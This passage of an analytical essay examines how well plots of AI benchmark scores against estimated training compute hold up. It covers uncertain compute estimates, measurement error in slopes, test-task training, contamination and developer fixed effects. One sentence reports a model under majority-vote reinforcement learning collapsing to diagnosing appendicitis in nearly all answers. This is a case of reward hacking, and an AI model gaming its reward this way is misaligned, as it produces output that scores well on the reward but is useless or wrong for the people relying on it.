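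It is harder to tell whether Epoch AI's plots of capability against compute follow this rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of the capability scale in the study by Ho and colleagues. The underlying equation gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α(θ − d))

σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The index is not circular, because compute does not appear in the equation, but a plot of the index against compute can be circular if some of the compute figures were estimated from benchmark scores.

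Ho and colleagues say they removed distilled models from their main analysis of compute, but they do not mention removing imputed values. They describe the pooled slope of 0.51 as based on all models with compute estimates, which, read literally, would include models like GPT-4o. Epoch AI's explanation of the index does not settle whether imputed values were included. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) has an earlier chart of two individual benchmarks. On one of them, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Denain left out OpenAI's o1 and many other top models because they had no compute estimate, but does not say whether the chart includes imputed estimates.

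If the ECI plot includes imputed compute values, they don't affect the slopes within the three Llama families, which are based on Meta's published figures. They could affect the pooled slope and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Imputation would overestimate the compute of a model with a good training recipe, so the model would look no more efficient than the models used to fit the curves, and progress would look slower than it was.

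### The disagreement over GPT-4.5

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely by method. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, using parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.AI that they warn are very uncertain.

Thompson guesses a model's size from clues such as its price per token, the chips its developer owns, private information from companies, and jumps in benchmark scores between generations. Using benchmark scores makes these estimates partly circular too. Thompson then estimates the training tokens from that size and a typical number of tokens per parameter, so an error in N tends to carry over into D. A size estimate that is double the true value can make 6ND four times too large. But Thompson's estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 matched the number xAI's chief executive later gave for both.

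A separate estimate comes from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI put the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the low ends of both ranges give

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The high ends give 5.7 × 10^26.

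| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | log C |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 25.8 |
| Cluster and duration, low ends | 1.2 × 10^26 | 26.1 |
| Cluster and duration, high ends | 5.7 × 10^26 | 26.8 |
| LifeArchitect.AI's parameters and tokens (Mertens and colleagues) | 4.0 × 10^27 | 27.6 |

The highest figure is about 60 times the lowest, and 7 to 32 times the cluster estimates. It is almost certainly too high. At the same speed per chip, reaching it would take about 700,000 H100s running for 165 days. That many chips would have roughly the computing power of the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in 2026, more than a year after GPT-4.5 came out. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

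The training compute imputed from GPT-4.5's scores is probably too low. The model scored lower than expected for its size, and lower scores produce a lower compute estimate. Plotting its scores against that estimate would hide its underperformance.

If GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP, its corrected score of 85% is slightly below what the equation of Mertens and colleagues predicts. With the cluster estimates and the same coefficients, the prediction drops to between 73% and 82%, so GPT-4.5 would have done better than expected. Compute would also have grown by a factor of about 150 to 700 between their first and last top models, instead of nearly 5,000, which would affect how they divide progress between compute and better methods. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depend on LifeArchitect.AI and got qualitatively similar results.

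Errors like this can spread from study to study. Thompson's *Models Table* lists both Mertens and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues among its users. If two studies take the same wrong figure from one source, their agreement is not independent evidence.

### What the errors do to the slope

The simplest case is an error that has nothing to do with the model's real compute or its score. Write x for the true log C and u for the error, so that the plot shows x + u. On average, the error doesn't change the covariance with the score, but it adds to the variance along the horizontal axis. The fitted slope becomes

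b · var(x)/(var(x) + var(u))

Random errors in the compute estimates shrink the fitted slope, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the true compute values have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so a true slope of 0.5 comes out as 0.4. Adding more models with equally poor estimates doesn't correct this.

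Epoch AI's confidence levels indicate roughly how large the errors are likely to be. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction. The table assumes that every model on the plot has the same confidence level and that the true values again have a standard deviation of 1.

| Confidence level | 90% interval | Standard deviation of log C | Slope multiplied by |
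|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The same errors flatten the line more when the models are close together in compute. With a true spread of 0.5 and an error of 0.5, the slope is cut in half. This is a serious problem for any line drawn only through the leading models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, so the real differences between those models are no larger than the uncertainty in a single "confident" estimate.

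The slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate for major developers falls from 1.096 for the half of the models with less compute to 0.467 for the half with more. Attenuation may also explain part of this drop, since the lower half contains no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whose compute figures are among the hardest to establish. But a tenfold increase in compute may really help less at large scale, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

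How much attenuation matters depends on what the slope is used for. The flattened slope is wrong for a developer who wants to know what ten times more compute would do. It is the right slope for predicting a score from another rough estimate of compute, as long as the new estimate has the same kind of error as the old ones. Better recipes at larger scale usually make the pooled slope too steep, while attenuation flattens it, so the two errors can cancel and leave the slope near the right value.

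The guesswork in compute estimates is concentrated in closed models at the right-hand end of the plot, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. Most small open models have published parameter and token counts. As an invented example, five models trained with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have log-odds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the true slope is 0.5 per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the compute estimate for one of these models is wrong by a factor of ten.

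| Misplaced model | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Middle model, ten times too high | 0.46 |
| Middle model, ten times too low | 0.46 |
| Largest model, ten times too high | 0.41 |
| Largest model, ten times too low | 0.59 |

Misestimating the compute of a model in the middle of the range shrinks the slope a little, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Overestimating the compute of the largest model flattens the line, and underestimating it makes the line steeper. Averaging over many closed models doesn't remove the problem if the estimates share a method that tends to err in one direction. The attenuation formula doesn't apply either, because it holds only when the errors are unrelated to compute.

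### What should count as training compute

Even with complete records, people would still have to decide which operations to count.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Epoch AI counts only these, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. Thompson lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With the total, it is 3.2 × 10^26, or 33 times as much. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek has the lowest compute factor of the major developers, at 2.3. This odd result could come from using total parameters, which would overstate the compute of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models and make the company look inefficient.

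Even when compute is counted correctly, models that activate only some of their parameters get more out of it than ordinary models do. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a model that activates one in eight of its parameters matches an ordinary model trained with three times the compute, and a model that activates one in thirty matches one trained with six times the compute. On a cross-model plot, this advantage looks like a better training recipe.

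Distillation and synthetic data raise a different problem, because a small model can benefit from the training of a larger one. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, so 6ND is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a larger model with 200 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, which adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 10^24. If the larger model's own training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, including it raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25, nearly 70 times the first figure. However, the larger model has many other uses, so attributing all of its training compute to one small model is hardly fair.

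Estimates usually count only the small model's own training and leave out the compute used to train the larger models it learned from. This explains part of why some developers appear so efficient. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest compute factors, both about 61. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. Minitron's recorded compute is 10^21.4 FLOP, which is enough for only about 100 billion tokens and excludes the training of the original.

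Ho and colleagues think many recent models used unknown amounts of synthetic data, so removing the models known to be distilled only partly solves the problem. When they put the distilled models back into their analysis, the estimated yearly fall in compute requirements changed from about sixfold to about fivefold, which is small compared with their other uncertainties.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, used to add little to a model's total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute in the main text-prediction stage than in post-training. Then developers learned to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. For OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, Epoch AI assumes that the extra training took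 between 1% and 30% of the compute of the base model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. Even an extra 30% moves a model's point only 0.11 orders of magnitude to the right. But Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1 at 2.28, so the step from one to the other is almost vertical on a cross-model plot. On their pooled slope, that gain of 0.51 corresponds to ten times more compute.

Adding together the compute used for text prediction and reinforcement learning also treats very different operations as the same. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from predicting text. However, what models do learn from reinforcement learning has been unusually valuable for benchmarks.

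Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. The same trained model can score higher when it uses more, so a single amount of training compute can correspond to several scores. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason, and Epoch AI does not impute compute for them. But a plot without reasoning models misses much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

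### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

All these choices affect where GPT-5 belongs on the plot. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Ho and colleagues say that it used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed similarly. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 used around 10^26. Ho and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a month of algorithmic progress, which would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

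GPT-5's final run needed less compute because of newer post-training methods, but that run doesn't include the experiments needed to develop them. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including final runs, was projected to almost double from 2024 to 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments count. GPT-5 is therefore to the left of GPT-4.5 on the plot if compute means only the final run, but probably to the right if it includes experiments. Epoch AI also raises, but does not settle, whether to count the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of the training data.

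The final-run definition may soon become harder to apply. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would go from using 1% as much compute as the main stage to 100% in eight months, although Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last much longer than a year.

Most public estimates for 2026 models are informal. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic probably uses.

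The company Pine AI estimates a model's size more systematically, by measuring how many obscure facts the model can recall and comparing the result with 89 open models of known size. Thompson reports that this method gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. For Grok-3 it gives 2.1 trillion, compared with the 3 trillion that xAI disclosed. Because the method infers size from a model's answers, plotting knowledge benchmark scores against compute figures based on it would again be circular.

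## Models prepared for the test to different degrees

Errors in the compute estimate move a model's point sideways on the plot. The score on the vertical axis can also be misleading, because some models were trained much more than others on the kind of question in the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It means training a model using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark sets, but not the benchmark's test questions. The developers of Qwen, MAP-Neo and OLMo 1.7 mixed instruction data into the main text-prediction stage. Stability AI rewrote some of the training text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores of many trial runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining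 Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a more direct method, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples so that a developer can train on the most similar ones. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so training on them is quite different from copying the test.

Contamination occurs when the training data include a benchmark's own questions or answers. Researchers agree that this should not happen, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The boundary between the two is blurry. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), for example, study "soft contamination", in which the training data restate a test question in different words.

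Scores also depend on the testing protocol, including how many solved examples the model sees before each question. Hugging Face's first public leaderboard used 5 for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC, the last two of which are also multiple-choice tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings from tests without examples to rankings from HELM, a project that provides examples. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four that require a free-form answer to match the key exactly. Only three models were in both datasets, so these figures are very rough.

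Software can matter as much as the prompt. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used testing program scored the official solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, at only about 70%. They helped fix the error in August 2025, but older scores from that program may still be in circulation.

Differences in protocol mostly add scatter if they are unrelated to compute. But they make the line steeper if large companies report their own best results while the scores for small open models come from a shared leaderboard.

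### Newer models' advantage at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, in exactly the same way. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and published token counts, so the team could use 6ND for compute. The two main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention practices like those at Qwen and Stability AI around that time. They then fitted

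A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, r is the chance level and ε is random noise. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches c_e and then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one (it does not stand for parameters here), so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Three passes through the mathematics data add only 0.03% to the tokens that Llama 2 7B had already been trained on. Afterwards the difference was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero, and the older models were the ones ahead on MMLU. Older models had gained much more from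 the fine-tuning, and some had jumped from chance level to well above it.

In the first of two checks, the team took only older models trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned one copy of each. The tuned copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones, which would be expected if some newer models had not trained on the test task. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals removed the difference again.

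The second check changed the test instead of the models. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, which doesn't show the model a list of options. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage. When the team listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, newer models led by more than 11 points, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data mostly removed the gap.

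| Comparison | Gap (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without tuning, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without tuning, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| Newer and older models, ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
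| Newer and older models, HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The change of format is the best evidence against contamination as the main explanation, because a model that had memorized ARC's answers should do well in either format. The reverse experiment fits too, since the gap on MMLU fell to 0.8 points in the cloze format. The newer models seem to be better at choosing among lettered options, without necessarily knowing more.

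Equal practice also changes comparisons between families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at any given compute, and Pythia stayed at chance level. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The 56 models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and by as many as 16.

Equal fine-tuning also removed much of the apparent progress. The team measured progress as the area between two curves, one through the best scores at each level of compute for the older models and the other through the best scores for all the models. This area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

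In this collection, test preparation changes the slope of a pooled line much less than it changes the height of a model's point. In the paper's list of models, the newer ones used about three times as much compute on average, and a line of N against log C has a slope of about 0.19. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, a straight line that ignores date would be too steep by 0.19 × 7.3, or about 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, on MMLU and by about 3.7 points on GSM8K. By comparison, Llama 2 gains well over 20 points on MMLU from ten times the compute. The bias would be larger in a collection where only the largest models were well prepared.

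### Emergence

Scores that stay near chance up to some amount of compute and then climb quickly are often called emergent. Emergence makes cross-model fits difficult, because the small models' scores are little help in predicting the large models' scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on MMLU practice questions and tested them at several points during fine-tuning. They estimated the compute at which scores rise above chance and fitted a straight line of accuracy against log C.

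| Practice examples | Scores leave chance level at (FLOP) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to roughly that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K, 320,000 examples lowered it from 2.2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP and raised the R² from 0.52 to 0.86.

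The larger Pythia models had therefore improved with extra compute, but their MMLU scores stayed flat because the test could not detect the improvement until they were fine-tuned for its format. Some researchers attribute emergence to all-or-nothing scoring and recommend a smoother measure, such as the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities, but on MMLU the sharp rise remained with the Brier score. Cloze questions gave a smoother curve without any fine-tuning. Other researchers leave the models as they are and predict such jumps from weaker models' scores on other benchmarks.

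The line with an R² of 0.95 describes models after further training on multiple-choice questions, so it would not predict the MMLU score of a new base model as released.

### Whether practice is the cause

An appendix to the paper sets out the assumptions behind the causal reading. A model's date affects how much compute its developer used and how much the model trained on the test task. Compute also affects training on the task, since a larger body of text is likely to contain more task-related data. All three affect the score. Nobody can observe how much a model has trained on the task, but fine-tuning might bring every model to the same level. If it does, any advantage that newer models keep is a direct effect of date, and the part that disappears is an effect of training on the task.

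On this reading, practice accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The direct effect is −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough that the true direct effect could be a gain or a loss of about 6 points.

One assumption is that practice after the main training stage works like practice during it. To support this, the team trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right 52% of the time on either benchmark, about as often as guessing. The two groups were then very similar on these measures, though a classifier trained on a few dozen models might miss a small difference.

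Another assumption is that practice stops helping after a certain amount, and that the fine-tuning reached that amount. The older models caught up, which supports this, but they would also have caught up if the fine-tuning had damaged the newer ones. The standard learning rate did lower the accuracy of several newer models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the team used a lower rate for them. To check whether the choice of rate mattered, the team gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and kept the older models' original settings. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, so a poor choice of learning rate doesn't explain why the older models caught up.

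The calculation also assumes that the effects of date, compute and practice add together. If practice helps strong models more than weak ones, no single number describes its effect.

Equal scores at equal compute can hide progress in another way. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute and scored about the same, but Llama 3 8B has about 1,900 training tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B has about 29. By the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, the smaller model should have a higher loss, and closing the gap would take roughly twice the compute. Its similar score suggests better data or methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find this result noteworthy and point out that smaller models are much cheaper to run. Their regression cannot show this advantage, because it includes compute but not the ratio of training tokens to parameters.

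The correction also works less well on some other benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, whereas their lead of about 1.5 points disappeared on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. The team suggests that the practice data may have been unsuitable for MMLU-Pro, because most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but it is also consistent with a small real improvement in the newer models.

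The team found much the same with 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. Newer models scored 6.3 points higher on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but giving all the models the same fine-tuning reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7 points.

### Whether readiness is itself a capability

Someone who wants to use a model as it is has good reason to prefer one that already handles the task. For that person, equal fine-tuning removes a useful difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't object to preparation, but they would give every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them. They draw an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

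In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) distinguish a model's readiness from its potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation, and recommend measuring both. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of all pairs of models. After fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put 88% of pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%.

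Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models alike. To test this, the team ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted new text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so their potential was largely measurable beforehand. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

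Whether to adjust scores for preparation depends on what the plot is for. Unadjusted scores are suitable for predicting the published score of next month's model, as long as developers keep preparing their models in the same way. A developer who wants to know what ten times the compute would add to its own recipe should hold practice fixed. That could mean keeping the same share of practice material in a larger body of text or reaching the same final level of familiarity with the test, and the two can give different slopes.

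The correction can be hard to apply because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' models were trained with at most 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lower cluster-based estimate for GPT-4.5. Nobody has made the same comparison for the closed models at the right-hand end of the plot.

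### Practice without a training set

Scores on reasoning benchmarks are hard to correct for differences in preparation, because the result depends on which worked solutions the model is trained on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the source.

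One proposal is to train models on the benchmark itself with reinforcement learning. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then writes 32 answers to each of the other questions and is rewarded for those that agree with the majority, so this second step needs no answer key.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the method removed almost all of that lead. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's output and kept its lead. Some post-training therefore seems to add an ability that equal practice cannot supply.

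The comparison is weakened because the scores before alignment came from other teams' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves. On MATH-500, one tuned Llama model went from a published 50.0% to 46.3% after extra practice, while its base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%. A difference in protocol may account for the drop and for a little of the narrowing. Wang and Heckel also cut answers off at 3,072 tokens in their own tests, which could hold back models that reason at greater length.

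The method also trains on the test questions, though without their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both. Majority voting is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where many answers can be correct. It also failed on a medical benchmark, where a model that skipped the first step learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

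### Test questions in the training data

Schaeffer and colleagues measured contamination by causing it. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text, at 20 tokens per parameter, and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. For each number of copies they fitted

L = E + K/C^α

where L is the loss on the official solutions, K and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. With clean data, the estimated floor was 3.59. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy were already below it. Taken literally, no amount of compute spent on clean data could match a single leaked copy.

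This conclusion relies on a long extrapolation from five small models, and a lower loss did not mean more correct answers. With up to ten copies, the models solved barely more problems than uncontaminated ones. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized solutions without learning the mathematics.

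The more important result for cross-model plots is that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Contamination can therefore make the line steeper even if every developer leaked the same questions equally often. But the opposite can happen when models train on a lot of additional text, because this diluted the effect and larger models lost their advantage more readily. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a similar experiment with multiple-choice benchmarks, models also forgot some of the leaked material, though 144 repetitions still had a measurable effect at the end of training. One copy of the MATH test set would be about a ten-millionth of the text that Llama 3 8B read.

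Fine-tuning can remove the effects of contamination as well as differences in test preparation. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for the clean models but rose for the heavily contaminated ones, which forgot solutions they had memorized. A gap that closes after equal fine-tuning might therefore have come from either contamination or unequal preparation, which makes the change of format in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' second check more important.

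### A changed order and a changed slope

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for contamination in 47 public models by comparing their scores on original test questions with their scores on paraphrases. A model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording. They first tried the method on models that another team had deliberately contaminated. Leaked test questions produced an average signal of 18.7 points, and legitimate training questions produced none.

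The public models' rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage on the original questions over both paraphrased and newly written ones. The largest advantage was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

The method compares models with each other, so it cannot detect contamination that helps all of them equally. The title's claim about inflated scores therefore rests mainly on earlier research. The method also misses models that memorized paraphrases. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that leaked answers can raise scores even when the test questions are reworded. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks whose correct answers nobody could work out from the question, then trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different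 half. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on the tasks whose answers a copy had seen, and the gap was nearly as large after paraphrasing. Rewording may have had such different effects in the two studies because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions, while Singh's only had to connect a label with an answer.

The slope can be wrong even if the models are in the right order. The table shows the log-odds of six invented models, first without contamination and then with two patterns of contamination.

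| Model | log C | Clean | Larger models gain more | Weaker model of each pair gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 22 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 23 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 23 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | 24 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | 24 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Slope | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation with clean scores | | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

If larger models gain more, the ranking doesn't change but the slope is 40% too steep. If only the weaker model of each pair gains, the models in every pair swap places but the slope is correct. A rank correlation of 0.997 is therefore reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of compute.

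The three clear cases that Xiao and Cheng found were all large models, with 34 to 110 billion parameters. This would tend to steepen a line, but not by much, because they were only three cases out of 188. Contamination shared by all the models could matter more. If it adds five points to every score, a model at 50% gains 0.2 in log-odds and a model at 90% gains 0.75, so the line becomes steeper in the upper half of the scale even though the models' ranking is unchanged.

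Correcting for this would require knowing how much of each test was in each model's training data. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers publish no such figures for most models, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without access to the data. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect signs. For example, Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for an unusual rise in scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after its release.

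## Adjusting for developer and release date

Nobody outside the companies can measure how good a training recipe was or how much practice a model had with the test. A regression can still remove the part of these differences that all of a developer's models share, and the part that all models from the same period share. Mertens and colleagues do this for the 809 models in their data, with the equation

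logit(y) = β₀ + β · log C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the corrected MMLU-Pro score, δ is a constant for the model's release period, ν is a constant for its developer, and ε is the residual.

Statisticians call constants like δ and ν fixed effects. The invented families A and B each have a slope of 0.5, but the pooled slope is 0.8 because B's models use more compute and have the better recipe. Giving each family its own constant amounts to subtracting each family's average compute and average log-odds from its models' values, then fitting one line to the results. In both families the compute values become −1, 0 and 1 and the log-odds become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the slope is 0.5. B's constant is 1 higher than A's, which is the true advantage of its recipe.

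Mertens and colleagues use a constant for each of ten major developers and for each of three groups of other developers (small, medium and large), rather than one for each family. Their three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The small developers and the first period are the baseline, so their constants are zero.

With the published coefficients, a small developer's model from the first period, trained with 10^23 FLOP, has expected log-odds of −21.10 + 0.789 × 23 = −2.95, or a corrected score of 5%. A Microsoft model from the last period, trained with the same compute, gets an extra 0.692 for its period and 1.407 for its developer, so its expected log-odds are −0.85 and its corrected score is 30%.

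### Compute factors

A compute factor M restates such an advantage as extra compute. It has to satisfy β · log(MC) = β · log C + δ. Because log(MC) = log M + log C, this gives

M = 10^(δ/β)

For the last period, 0.692/0.789 is 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. For Microsoft, 1.407/0.789 is 1.78, so its factor relative to small developers is about 61. Because the constants add, the factors multiply, and the small developer in the example would have needed about 460 times as much compute to match Microsoft's model.

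The constant for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than the one for the last period. So all the shared progress the regression detects came between the first two periods, around October 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their models close to that date, so some of the factor of 7.5 may be test preparation.

Because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated factors. Its standard error is 0.192, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Even if the constants were exactly right, the factor for shared progress could be from 4 to 47, and Microsoft's could be from 16 to 2,500.

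The slope also depends on which models are in the sample. Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation separately to the major developers' models, to the half of those models trained with less compute, and to the half trained with more. The compute factors here, except the 7.5, are calculated from their published coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Slope | Constant for last period | Compute factor |
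|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
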